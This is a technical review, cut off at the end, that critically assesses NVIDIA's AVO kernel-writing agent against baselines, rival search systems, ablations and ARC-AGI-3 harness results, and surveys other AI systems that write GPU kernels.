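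Chen and colleagues used the head layout of another Qwen model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. AVO's kernel was faster at all four sequence lengths. With eight sequences of 4,096 tokens, the running time fell from 1.785 to 0.435 milliseconds, a 4.1× speedup.

The reference, Flash Linear Attention, is a widely used library written in Triton, while AVO's agent works in CUDA and PTX. Triton leaves many low-level decisions to a compiler, which can make kernels much slower on Blackwell. In the *JustGoal* study, an agent first wrote its GatedDeltaNet kernel in Triton, and it took 302 microseconds on a batch of long sequences. The agent estimated that Triton could not get below about 146, moved to CUDA, and eventually reached about 96 by programming the B200's newest tensor-core instructions directly. Those inputs and that chip differ from AVO's, but a threefold improvement within a single run suggests that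 much of the 4.1× was available to anyone who rewrote the kernel for Blackwell.

FlashInfer, a library of kernels for serving language models, has a GatedDeltaNet kernel that is a stronger reference than Flash Linear Attention, but Chen and colleagues report no comparison with it. The *Technical Report* (2026) on one team's GatedDeltaNet entry in a kernel-writing contest warns that, because the contest measured speedups against a simple reference, an entry could score well and still be slower than FlashInfer's optimized kernel. Flash Linear Attention is a harder baseline to beat than a simple reference, but a fourfold speedup over it does not show how AVO's kernel compares with the best ones.

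Triangle attention comes from AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold2 keeps a vector for every pair of amino acids in a protein. Triangle attention updates each pair's vector using other pairs that share an amino acid with it, which helps the model keep the three distances in each triangle of amino acids consistent.

The baseline here is cuEquivariance, NVIDIA's library for its own chips. With the sequence length fixed at 512, AVO's kernel took 4.7% to 5.5% less time than cuEquivariance at every head dimension from 8 to 128. This is close to the agent's results on ordinary attention, where the baseline was also a kernel that NVIDIA had optimized.

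### Mixture-of-experts and 4-bit matrix multiplication

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The benchmark uses the layer from DeepSeek-V3, which picks eight experts per token. As *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes, the kernel has to score the experts for each token, gather the tokens by expert, convert them to the 8-bit format FP8, do two rounds of matrix multiplication, and return the weighted results to their original positions.

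The 19 inputs are more realistic than the attention grid. The workloads in *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) come from SGLang, a program for serving language models, so the input lengths are irregular and go up to 14,107 tokens. However, short inputs dominate the average, since 16 of the 19 have 80 tokens or fewer by Luo and colleagues' count.

"FlashInfer-Bench reference" must mean FlashInfer's optimized kernel rather than the plain PyTorch program that defines the correct answer. Luo and colleagues found FlashInfer's kernel 47 times as fast as the PyTorch program, so a kernel only 1.6 times as fast as that program would be about 29 times slower than FlashInfer's.

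FlashInfer's kernels are a credible baseline, since experts wrote them and serving programs use them in production (Du, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026, *AdaExplore*). But several agents have beaten this particular kernel by a similar amount. In the official evaluation of the same contest, Luo and colleagues' kernel was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's, and the best entry in the track for human–AI teams was 1.68 times as fast. Luo and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind AVO, though people redirected their agents when progress stalled.

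AVO's 1.604× speedup is in the same range as the contest entries. The small difference means little, since the speedup of Luo and colleagues' kernel itself varied from 1.97× on their own machine (92.68/47.08) to 1.71× in the official test. Separate teams all found gains of about 60–70%, which reflects the room for improvement in FlashInfer's kernel as much as the ability of any one agent. AVO's achievement was reaching that range in a day without human steering.

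Grouped matrix multiplication is part of a mixture-of-experts layer. Each expert receives a different number of tokens, and the kernel does all the resulting multiplications in one launch. The kernel uses MXFP4, a block-scaled format with 4 bits per number. Over 20 workloads (five layers at four token counts each), AVO's kernel averaged 1.102 times the speed of OpenAI's.

AVO gained only 10% on OpenAI's kernel, which is also written in Triton, so a Triton reference is not always weak. Triton's compiler may handle matrix multiplication better than attention or GatedDeltaNet because matrix multiplication has no softmax or running memory to schedule around the tensor cores.

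### MiniMax Sparse Attention

The last operation is MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), a method for language models from the Chinese company MiniMax, which Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. Chen and colleagues mistakenly call it "sparse multiple-sequence-alignment (MSA) attention", which would make it another tool from biology, but the reference they give is to MiniMax's work.

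The method saves computation by skipping most of a long text. It divides the keys into blocks of 128 tokens, and a small extra component scores the blocks for each query. The model then computes exact attention over the 16 chosen blocks, which always include the query's own block. Each query therefore attends to at most 2,048 tokens, however long the text is.

AVO's kernel averaged 1.492 times the speed of MiniMax's released kernel, which MiniMax wrote for the B200's type of GPU rather than porting it from an older chip. But Lai and colleagues published the operation in June 2026, so outside engineers had had only months to improve the kernel, compared with years of work on ordinary attention.

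The test inputs were also short for this method, which Lai and colleagues designed for texts of hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens. Chen and colleagues tested lengths of 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. With 2,048 tokens per query, sparse attention still handles about three quarters of the token pairs that full causal attention would at a length of 4,096, and about an eighth at 32,768. MiniMax had little reason to tune the shortest of these cases, and the published average combines them with the longer ones.

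### Search time and the strength of the reference

Across the five operations, longer searches did not bring larger gains. Seven days on triangle attention yielded about 5%, while one day on the mixture-of-experts layer yielded 60%. The room for improvement that human engineers had left explains this difference better than the agent's effort does. The small margins over cuDNN and cuEquivariance are therefore stronger evidence of the agent's skill than the 4.1× gain.

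None of the five kernels has had a test like the 80-shape sweep. Chen and colleagues supplied a benchmark for correctness and speed for each task, and they apparently judged the finished kernel on the same benchmark. The risk of overfitting is greater for at least the mixture-of-experts kernel than for attention. Luo and colleagues found that routing and launch overhead limit its speed on the shortest inputs, while matrix multiplication takes most of the time on the longest, so tuning for one length may not help at another.

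The unbroken run of wins is also specific to Blackwell. On an older H100, where the agent had about 11 hours per task, its kernel for one form of prefill beat FlashInfer's on only 10.5% of the workloads.

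## How much of the gain comes from the agent's design

The H100 result comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues tried to show that AVO's design was responsible for its gains. But Claude Opus 4.6, the language model inside AVO, might write fast kernels in almost any harness, and a long enough search might succeed whatever the agent's design. A fair test would give several harnesses the same model and search time. Chen and colleagues gave AVO and three rival systems the same search time, but they don't say which models the rivals used.

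### How the rivals search

OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve and searches in the same way, with islands and a MAP-Elites archive.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) works in a similar way but is designed to waste fewer samples. It adds a rule for choosing parent programs that balances known high scorers against less explored ones, and a filter that rejects new code too similar to what the search already has. It also adds a bandit algorithm, which learns which of several language models is producing the most useful programs and calls that one more often.

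In both systems an idea exists only as a program. If the model's first attempt at a good idea contains a syntax error, the program scores zero and the idea may be lost with it. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *K-Search*, separate the idea from the code. Their system keeps a tree of proposals, each consisting of an earlier program, a change described in plain language, and a priority between 0 and 1 that the language model assigns. K-Search then repeats three steps:

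1. The controller takes the proposal with the highest priority.
2. The model writes code for it, and the controller tests each version, until seven attempts in a row bring no improvement.
3. The model reads the results, adds new proposals, changes priorities and deletes unpromising branches.

Cao and colleagues trace one such search on a decode kernel for multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek-V3 uses to store keys and values in compressed form. Of the three initial proposals, the model gave the highest priority to processing the heads together, based on a predicted 16-fold cut in memory traffic. Another proposal was to split the sequence of keys into chunks and process them in parallel. At round 42 the model deleted this proposal as a starting point, then added a lighter version of it as a refinement of the kernel that was already working. The best kernel came at round 102 of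 120.

K-Search is the competing system most similar to AVO, since its model plans the search and gets several attempts at each idea. But the order of the steps is fixed, and the model cannot choose to consult a manual or run its own tests. K-Search also performed well on a public contest task from AlphaFold3, where its kernel took 1,030 microseconds, compared with 1,074 for the best earlier entry and 1,161 for TTT-Discover. However, Cao and colleagues timed their K-Search kernel on their own machine after the contest had closed. K-Search needed 300 attempts, compared with 25,600 for TTT-Discover.

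### The contest on an H100

Chen and colleagues used three of the four tasks in the K-Search paper: decode with grouped-query attention (GQA), decode with MLA, and prefill with MLA. Unlike the prefill kernels of the seven-day run, a decode kernel processes only one new token per sequence. It therefore does little arithmetic for each key it reads, and memory traffic usually limits its speed.

On each task AVO had as much time as K-Search, the slowest of the rivals, had needed. This averaged 11.22 hours. Cao and colleagues score a kernel by its speed relative to the expert-written kernel in FlashInfer:

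score = 100 × (FlashInfer's time / new kernel's time), or 0 if the output is wrong

The final score is the average over all of a task's workloads, so 100 means roughly equal speed. The table combines the scores from Cao and colleagues' own runs with AVO's results in NVIDIA's comparison:

| Task | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | K-Search | AVO's lead over K-Search | Workloads where AVO beat FlashInfer |
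|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA decode | 44.2 | 27.7 | 76.0 | 33.0% | 60.4% |
| MLA decode | 39.9 | 34.7 | 47.1 | 38.6% | No figure given |
| MLA prefill | 19.5 | 11.3 | 57.4 | 22.0% | 10.5% |

The geometric mean of AVO's three leads is about 31%. If K-Search did as well in NVIDIA's rerun as in its developers' own tests, AVO's kernels would score about 101 on GQA decode, level with the experts, and about 65 and 70 on the two MLA tasks, well behind them. These estimates agree with the shares of workloads AVO won. Chen and colleagues write that AVO can match or exceed expert kernels "on a meaningful fraction of workloads". That is fair for GQA decode but generous for MLA prefill, where AVO lost on about nine workloads in ten.

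ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve scored low for different reasons. In Cao and colleagues' logs for GQA decode, most of ShinkaEvolve's programs scored zero, so it used much of its budget to extend broken code. OpenEvolve produced many working programs that were slower than its current best. Both also settled on a simpler design for GQA decode, in which one group of threads reads a whole sequence alone. K-Search divided each sequence among several groups and merged their partial results. This is faster for large batches but requires extra coordination when there is only one sequence, and in that case K-Search sometimes lost to both.

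### What the comparison held constant

Chen and colleagues conclude that matching the time and hardware isolates "the variation operator itself as the source of the gains". This would follow only if all four systems also used the same language model. They state that every condition in their other experiments shared one model, but for this experiment they say only that AVO used its usual setup and that they followed K-Search's "benchmarking script and evaluation protocol".

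In the original K-Search experiments, all three competing systems ran on Google's gemini-3-pro-preview. If Chen and colleagues kept that choice, they compared Claude Opus 4.6 in one harness with a Gemini model in three others, and the 31% combines the effects of model and harness. Using a single model also put ShinkaEvolve at a disadvantage in the K-Search experiments, because its bandit had no other models to choose from.

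Results on a fourth kernel, the FP8 mixture-of-experts layer, suggest that the model could matter a great deal. Cao and colleagues also tried K-Search with Gemini on this layer, using a B200, and reached a score of 44.1, less than half of FlashInfer's speed. AVO's kernel was 1.6 times as fast as FlashInfer's, and Luo and colleagues' contest entry, which came from a different harness, was 1.7 times as fast. Both harnesses ran Claude Opus 4.6. But both were also agents that could run their own tests, and each had an advantage that K-Search lacked, because AVO had 24 hours and people redirected the contest agents. The gap could therefore come from the model, from agentic harnesses in general, or from those other advantages, so it is weak evidence that AVO's particular design is needed.

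The systems may also have used different amounts of resources in the same number of hours. Chen and colleagues give no token counts, costs or numbers of tests for any of the four systems. Cao and colleagues limited each system to 120 tests, which over 11.22 hours comes to one every 5.6 minutes. AVO had a time limit but apparently no limit on tests, and it could use as many tokens between tests as time allowed. Without token counts or costs, a buyer who pays per token can't tell how much more, if anything, the 31% gain cost.

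Even the running time may not have been the same for all three rival methods. Chen and colleagues call K-Search the most time-consuming of the three, which implies that OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve finished earlier, but the caption to the paper's results gives 11.22 hours for all methods. This discrepancy does not affect the lead over K-Search.

Cao and colleagues ran each system three times per kernel and published the range of results. Chen and colleagues do not mention repeated runs or show any spread, so readers cannot tell how much of a 22% lead might be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, though, because there were leads on all three tasks.

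### Removing the supervisor and the knowledge base

An ablation avoids the problem of different models by comparing AVO with reduced versions of itself. Chen and colleagues removed the supervisor, which redirects a stalled search, and separately the knowledge base of manuals and existing kernels. Each version had 24 hours per task, with the same model, tools, tests and type of GPU. The percentages show how much longer each reduced version's kernel took than the full version's:

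| Version | GQA decode, H100 | FP8 mixture-of-experts, B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Full AVO | 18.39 µs | 327.16 µs |
| Without the supervisor | 34.57 µs (+88%) | 484.01 µs (+48%) |
| Without the knowledge base | 18.84 µs (+2%) | 373.69 µs (+14%) |

The three kinds of stall that Chen and colleagues observed help explain the supervisor's large effect. When the agent repairs one compilation error after another, each repair looks like progress, even if the underlying design can never work. The agent can also switch between fast but wrong kernels and slow but correct ones when the speed comes from leaving out something the result needs, such as a memory fence, because putting it back removes the gain. The slowdowns from extra registers and from reduced parallel work are connected, because fewer threads can run at once when each needs more registers.

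In all three cases, each of the agent's steps can be reasonable even though the sequence leads nowhere. A supervisor that reviews the whole search is more likely to notice this. The ablation cannot show how elaborate the supervisor needs to be. A timer that restarted the agent from its best kernel every few hours might achieve much of the same effect, but Chen and colleagues did not try one. They also gave both versions the same number of hours rather than the same number of tokens, so the full version got some extra reasoning from the supervisor's reviews.

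Without a supervisor, the agent might not have beaten K-Search on GQA decode at all. After 24 hours, its kernel still took 34.57 microseconds. Chen and colleagues do not publish the running time of AVO's 11-hour kernel, which was 33% faster than K-Search's. If it was 26 microseconds or less, K-Search's kernel took at most about 34.6. This estimate is rough, because the two experiments may average over workloads differently. If the agent does need a supervisor to beat K-Search, the benefit would come less from letting a model choose its next step freely, which is AVO's central idea, than from checking on those choices.

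The knowledge base had a small effect, probably because the language model had already seen CUDA manuals and many kernels in training, especially for the H100, which is older than the B200. The larger loss on the mixture-of-experts layer fits this explanation, since that kernel ran on a B200 and needed newer hardware features. However, two tasks are too few to confirm it.

Chen and colleagues report one running time for each version and task, with no sign of repeated runs. Their experiment with several lineages gives some idea of how much results vary. On the same GQA decode task, the best of eight separate runs reached 15.54 microseconds after 32 hours, 15% less than in the single 24-hour run. Part of that difference comes from the extra eight hours and part from picking the best of eight. If chance accounts for even a small share of it, the 2% difference from removing the knowledge base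 on GQA decode is too small to be meaningful, and the 14% difference on mixture-of-experts is uncertain.

The supervisor's effect is much larger and is in the same direction on both tasks, so it is probably real. Its exact size is uncertain, because a single run that got stuck early and never recovered could produce a figure like 88%.

AVO's headline results came from a different task, the seven-day attention run, which Chen and colleagues did not repeat without the supervisor or without the knowledge base. The knowledge base probably mattered more in that run than in these two tasks, because it contained the source code of FA4, which the agent's attention kernel closely resembles. The supervisor may also have mattered more, since the agent had more time to get stuck, and the committed versions did show long plateaus.

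The ablations also did not vary the language model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the final kernel depends on "the capability of the underlying model", but every published AVO kernel came from Claude Opus 4.6 or, where they do not name a model, from what they describe as the same setup. The most direct test of the harness would be to give the same model an ordinary coding tool, the same scoring script and seven days to work, but they did not run this test either.

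### Eight lineages instead of one

More search can mean a longer run or several runs at once. Chen and colleagues tested the second option on the three H100 tasks. They started eight AVO runs that never saw each other's work, and eight more that pooled their kernels and measurements every four hours. Both groups ran for 32 hours, or up to 256 GPU-hours per task:

| Task | Best of eight isolated runs | Eight runs with sharing | Reduction |
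|---|---|---|---|
| GQA decode | 15.54 µs | 14.65 µs | 5.7% |
| MLA decode | 20.58 µs | 17.98 µs | 12.6% |
| MLA prefill | 32.90 µs | 31.57 µs | 4.0% |

Sharing designs between runs helps if one run finds a good memory layout and another finds a good way to divide the work, because a third can then combine them. A run stuck on a poor design can also switch to a better one. These are the usual arguments for populations in evolutionary search.

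Chen and colleagues stress that sharing won "even against the best of eight isolated runs", which makes the baseline sound stricter than it is. The shared result is presumably also the best kernel from its group, so the comparison is between the best kernel from each group. They rightly call the evidence preliminary. Each task had only one group of each kind, so if sharing made no difference, it would still come out ahead on all three tasks one time in eight.

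On GQA decode, eight sharing runs produced a kernel that ran in 20% less time than the one from a single 24-hour run. They used up to 256 GPU-hours, more than ten times as much GPU time, and probably a similar multiple of the tokens. The gain was much smaller than the apparent effect of the supervisor. More search time clearly helps, but with diminishing returns, as in the seven-day run.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the 30% baseline

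NVIDIA made a broader claim about the harness based on AVO's perfect score in the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. In the subtitle of its August blog post, NVIDIA credited "system design" with helping to raise Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the score, which is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. A completed level earns 100% if the agent uses as many actions as first-time human players, up to 115% if it uses fewer, and less than 100% if it uses more. Unfinished levels earn nothing, later levels count for more, and each game's score is capped at 100. So an agent can score 100 without playing perfectly, and two agents with that score may have used different numbers of actions.

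The 30% comes from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a verified score of 30.16% at the "High" reasoning setting. ARC Prize verifies only scores on its hidden test games, so NVIDIA's subtitle compares a score on those games with one on the public games. Han and colleagues calculated from ARC Prize's published results that Opus 5 scored 40.68 on the 25 public games in the official harness. The gain on the public games is therefore from about 41 to 100, though the reasoning settings still differ.

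Later in the post, NVIDIA warns that the setups differ and that AVO has no result on the hidden games, both of which weaken the subtitle's claim.

Other harnesses did about as well with the same model. VISTA, which Han and colleagues built at MIT, also scored 100 with Opus 5, as did Tycho, which has the model write a program that simulates each game. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same score for an open-source toolkit. Because four different harnesses scored at or near 100 with the same model, AVO's score is weak evidence for the value of supervision, persistent memory or any other feature specific to AVO.

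AVO used 12% fewer actions than VISTA, according to NVIDIA's figures. The October version of the VISTA paper reports 7,302 actions for Opus 5 instead of 7,542, which reduces the difference to 9%. Both agents used far fewer actions than human players, who needed 17,135. NVIDIA says the comparison with VISTA was not controlled, because the two systems differ in memory, context management and how the game is presented to the model. The systems are also not independent, since NVIDIA modeled its game interface on VISTA's design.

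NVIDIA also tried AVO with a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on some of the harder games. Sol often reached a given level in less time, while Opus used fewer actions. This is the only published case of AVO running with different models on the same task, and NVIDIA calls the comparison preliminary.

### What changes when only the harness changes

Han and colleagues provide the kind of evidence that the AVO experiments lack. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a series of increasingly capable harnesses and measured its score on the same 25 games. Each row builds on the one above:

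| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with each screen as a grid of numbers | 13.33 |
| Images instead of grids | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, summarized when it gets too long | 65.82 |
| Two files for notes, with advice on using them | 70.05 |
| A store of all past screens, which the model can search and enlarge | 94.10 |
| Exact pixel values on request | 99.00 |

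With the model fixed, the harness accounts for a rise from 13 to 99. The table also shows that the effect of a single part can be misleading. Replacing number grids with images added 34 points at the start, but switching back to grids in the finished harness hardly changed the score. This is probably because a grid takes about 4,000 tokens and an image about 300, so grids quickly fill the model's context. That matters much less when the harness lets the model look up old material than when it discards it. The measured effect of AVO's supervisor could likewise depend on the rest of the system. With a different form of memory, the agent might get stuck less often and need less supervision.

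OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the official harness held Sol back. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The "model alone" score therefore reflected a handicap imposed by the official harness, and much of the apparent benefit of better harnesses came from removing it.

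The best-controlled test is ARC Prize's own, because it used the hidden games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses for one model at the same reasoning settings. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarizes long conversations. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 with the standard harness and 98.6% for $17,332 with the other. Better memory improved the score and lowered the cost, because the model finished the games in fewer actions. AVO's persistent memory serves the same purpose, but in this test the memory came from OpenAI's ordinary developer tools.

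The model still matters. In ARC Prize's official tests on the hidden games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, Opus 5 30.2% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. VISTA brought Sol and Opus 5 to 99 and 100 on the public games, but GLM-5.3 Flash, a weaker model with open weights, reached only 67 in the same harness. A good harness seems to bring out abilities a model already has, and a weaker model has fewer of them. If kernel writing works the same way, Claude Opus 4.6 was necessary for AVO's result, and the harness determined how much of the model's ability showed in the final code.

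### ARC Prize on harness results

ARC Prize does not appear to have commented on AVO's score, but it has taken a position on harnesses. Its co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI's experiment in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general-purpose settings that a company offers to all its customers, provided it reports the settings and the cost, but rejects benchmark-specific harnesses and those that "contain knowledge about the benchmark format".

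AVO falls between the two. NVIDIA developed the agent, its memory and its supervisor for other work, but connected them to the games through an interface modeled on VISTA's. Chollet's rule would probably exclude that interface. NVIDIA also hasn't released AVO, so its customers can't choose it as they can choose OpenAI's settings.

The rule addresses a real risk. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind AVO's kernels, scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Han and colleagues also note that the public games came out before the models they used, so the games may have been in the training data. AVO's interface is more general than a harness for a single game, and the agent received no rules or goals. Only a run on ARC Prize's hidden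 set can show whether it would score as well on games that neither the model nor its engineers could have seen.

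## Other AI systems that write GPU kernels

At least one AI system sped up attention before AVO, and several rivals have appeared since. How much a published speedup means depends on the baseline, which was one of the fastest kernels in the world for some systems and a generic implementation for others. It also depends on whether the system worked alone or was directed by experts.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training

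Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, ten months before AVO. Novikov and colleagues applied its loop, in which a model edits sampled parent programs, to two kernels. One multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the sizes of the tiles into which this kernel cuts its matrices, and left the kernel itself unchanged. The engineers collected input shapes from real use, let AlphaEvolve tune the rule on half of them and tested it on the rest. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule Google's experts had designed, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. A 23% speedup cuts a kernel's running time by 19%, so this kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time before the change.

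The other was a FlashAttention kernel for running a transformer on GPUs. AlphaEvolve edited the kernel's compiler-generated low-level code and made the kernel 32% faster in one configuration. That is three times AVO's best lead over FA4, but Novikov and colleagues compared the kernel's speed with that of their own starting code, not with cuDNN or another competing library. In both cases people chose the code and wrote the scoring function, and AlphaEvolve then searched without their help. For the attention kernel, experts also checked that the final edits were correct for all inputs.

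### KernelEvolve in production at Meta

Meta needs many kernels more than it needs one perfect kernel, because it runs its ranking models on chips from several makers, including its own MTIA accelerator, and each operation needs a separate kernel for each chip. *KernelEvolve* (Liao, Qin et al., 2025) describes an agent that searches a graph of candidate programs and looks up relevant notes in a persistent knowledge base. The notes are essential for Meta's own chips because language models saw no code for them in training.

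The agent produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operation and chip that the team tested. On production workloads its kernels were 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch baselines, and development time fell from weeks to hours. Speedups this large are mostly due to the choice of baseline, since a general-purpose PyTorch implementation is much easier to outperform than cuDNN.

More importantly, Meta reportedly uses KernelEvolve, whereas NVIDIA has not reported any product that uses AVO's attention kernel. *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, a June 2026 newsletter article by maderix, reports that KernelEvolve raised the throughput of an advertising model by 60% on NVIDIA GPUs, and training throughput on MTIA by more than 25%. These figures are second-hand, and the article does not describe the code that the agent replaced.

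### The FlashInfer contest at MLSys 2026

The contest that produced Luo and colleagues' mixture-of-experts kernel makes it possible to compare agents working with and without human direction. Teams had 13 weeks, from 22 January to 24 April, to optimize five kernels, according to *FastKernels* (2026). The kernels covered the mixture-of-experts layer, GatedDeltaNet, and DeepSeek's sparse attention, which selects a limited number of keys for each query. The organizers received 245 submissions.

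MLSys, the machine-learning systems conference that hosted the contest, evaluated two tracks separately. In the full-agent track, each team submitted an agent that had to reproduce its kernel from start to finish. In the agent-assisted track, people could work with agents, and each team submitted only the kernel.

A University of Washington team called SyFI placed first on GatedDeltaNet and third on sparse attention among the full agents, and second on GatedDeltaNet among the assisted entries. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, report that coding agents wrote every line of the kernels. The team used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 interchangeably. The agent wrote a correct version in Triton, translated it to CUDA, and then repeatedly profiled and improved it.

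In the assisted mode, a team member could contribute expertise without writing code, for example by telling the agent to use tensor cores in a certain place, try warp specialization, or adapt the schedule to small inputs. Such decisions shape a fast kernel, even when stated in one sentence. In the full-agent mode, the agent made these decisions too, so the first-place result in that mode is better evidence of what an agent can do alone.

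Kamahori and colleagues write that their assisted GatedDeltaNet entry placed second, "behind the hands-off one". A reader could take this to mean that the autonomous agent beat the best human-guided team. But the two tracks had separate rankings, and the assisted winner was another team, Kachua. The *Technical Report* by a lower-placed team, MSInfer, collects average running times from the assisted track:

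| Team | Place | Decode | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kachua | 1st | 5.4–5.5 µs | 61 µs |
| LLM-CUDA | 3rd | 6.2 µs | 52 µs |
| MSInfer | Outside the top three | 9.3 µs | 239 µs |

The first two rows come from the teams' own reports and repositories, so small differences between them mean little. The third-placed team lists a faster prefill than the winner. MSInfer's prefill took about four times as long as either because of its design. MSInfer and its agents sped up each update to GatedDeltaNet's memory but still processed one token at a time. Kachua grouped tokens into chunks and rewrote the updates as matrix multiplications, which the tensor cores can do. MSInfer's many small edits brought large gains at first, but progress then stalled because none of them changed the token-by-token structure of the computation.

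The same team also learned how much a speedup depends on how the baseline is measured. On a rented cloud GPU, its decode kernel seemed to be 1.98 times as fast as FlashInfer's. In an extra official round on a B200, it was only 0.80 times as fast. The team's kernel took 8.12 microseconds there, down from 14.8, but FlashInfer's time fell from 29.3 to 6.55.

The published results give placings for the two tracks' winners more often than speeds. MIT's Kernel Design Agents won the full-agent track on the mixture-of-experts layer. The best assisted entry on that layer was slightly slower than the kernel by Luo and colleagues. Prize rules tied to US export controls kept Luo's team off the winners' list. Because there is no official speed for MIT's entry, these results don't show how much difference human direction made.

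*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma et al., 2026) gives a closer comparison, because one team built both kinds of entry and measured them on the same workloads against the same baselines. The assisted kernels were faster, and two of the full-agent kernels, for mixture-of-experts and GatedDeltaNet decode, were slower than FlashInfer's. Part of the gap may come from a weaker harness, since the full-agent entries ran on LoongFlow, with its fixed order of steps, while Claude Code and Codex wrote the assisted kernels.

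### CAKE and a compiler built for agents

All these agents write in languages designed for people. If a kernel hangs, the agent usually learns only that it hung. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to change that by developing a compiler together with the agents that use it. The project, from NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University, appeared in August. The team includes Zihao Ye and Tianqi Chen, who also worked on AVO, and Shiyi Cao, who led K-Search.

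In CAKE, the agent writes a schedule, a program that names the groups of warps, their memory buffers and the barriers between them. The compiler works out addresses and other mechanical details. It also checks the schedule before anything runs, and can identify the buffer or hand-off that breaks a rule. A cost model estimates which candidates will be slow, so the agent doesn't spend GPU time on them. AVO's agent lacks this kind of feedback, and adding it might shorten the agent's chains of compilation errors.

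Agents also improve the compiler. If many candidates fail in the same way, the agents write a new check for that failure, and if a schedule cannot express a hardware feature, they add support for it. Each change has to pass tests on the existing kernels, and people decide whether to merge it.

Ye and colleagues ran a controlled test of the new language. The task was the main step of k-means clustering, which assigns each of many points to the nearest of 1,024 centers. Both groups of agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same harness, tests and budget of 80 million tokens. One group wrote CAKE schedules and the other wrote CUDA and PTX directly, as AVO does. No agent could see an existing low-level implementation. The speeds are relative to a tuned Triton kernel:

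| Language | Median of three runs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| CAKE | 1.144× | 1.041× to 1.205× |
| CUDA and PTX | 0.928× | 0.852× to 1.151× |

This is better evidence than most comparisons between kernel agents because both sides use the same model. But it covers only one task and one input shape, and the two sides' ranges overlap. The CUDA runs also had not leveled off when their tokens ran out, while all three CAKE runs had, so a longer search might have closed some of the gap. The result is therefore stronger evidence that CAKE saves effort than that it leads to a faster final kernel.

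CAKE's agents were allowed to read the expert code for established kernels. Their kernels matched or beat the expert versions in ten of eleven comparisons and reached 96.5% of the expert speed in the other. On a batch of four sequences of 8,192 tokens without a causal mask, CAKE's forward kernel was 0.45% faster than FA4's, and its backward kernel was 4.7% faster. AVO's forward kernel was also level with FA4 at this length. CAKE's largest gains in this group, about 27%, were on kernels that score keys for sparse attention, where the agents tried optimizations that the originals lacked.

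Ye and colleagues also submitted four kernel changes to FlashInfer, so outsiders can inspect that work. One of them, a mixture-of-experts kernel, was 6.2 times as fast as FlashInfer's version when the timer covered the whole call, but only 1.2 times as fast when it covered just the work on the GPU. Most of the larger speedup came from launching fewer separate programs.

### Hazy Research's discarded abstraction layer

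Hazy Research, a Stanford group, maintains ThunderKittens, a library of C++ building blocks that hides some of the difficulty of GPU programming. In 2025 its researchers used an abstraction layer to write megakernels for Llama models. A megakernel combines many operations in a single GPU program, which avoids the pauses between separate kernels. Even with this layer, the researchers spent a couple of months on deadlocks and on race conditions, in which the result depends on which warp acts first.

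For a mixture-of-experts megakernel in 2026, Sul and Ré dropped the abstraction layer. They explain in *Retire the Abstractions*, published in August, that they described the design to agents in rough prose and the agents wrote code directly for the target chip. Sul and Ré expect libraries such as ThunderKittens to become unnecessary, perhaps within a year.

Sul and Ré say they still did much of the work themselves. An agent can now quickly produce a top-quality matrix multiplication, but only after someone tells it which PTX instructions to use and how to divide the warps. It cannot produce a megakernel from a single request. They also call themselves a single, biased sample because they know the field deeply, and they are unsure whether a newcomer would get the same results. They add that custom megakernels make shared testing harder for other programmers, since ten teams using one library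 all test the same parts, but each team with its own megakernel has its own bugs.

The post contains no benchmark figures, so it doesn't show whether agents work better with or without an abstraction layer. CAKE's test is stronger evidence, and it favors a layer. The two positions are compatible, though, because the layers help in different ways. ThunderKittens reduces how much people have to keep in mind, and CAKE catches agents' mistakes early. Sul and Ré kept their own ways to catch mistakes: reference implementations, numerical tolerances and a sense of what a good profile looks like.

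### A fixed shift instead of rescaling

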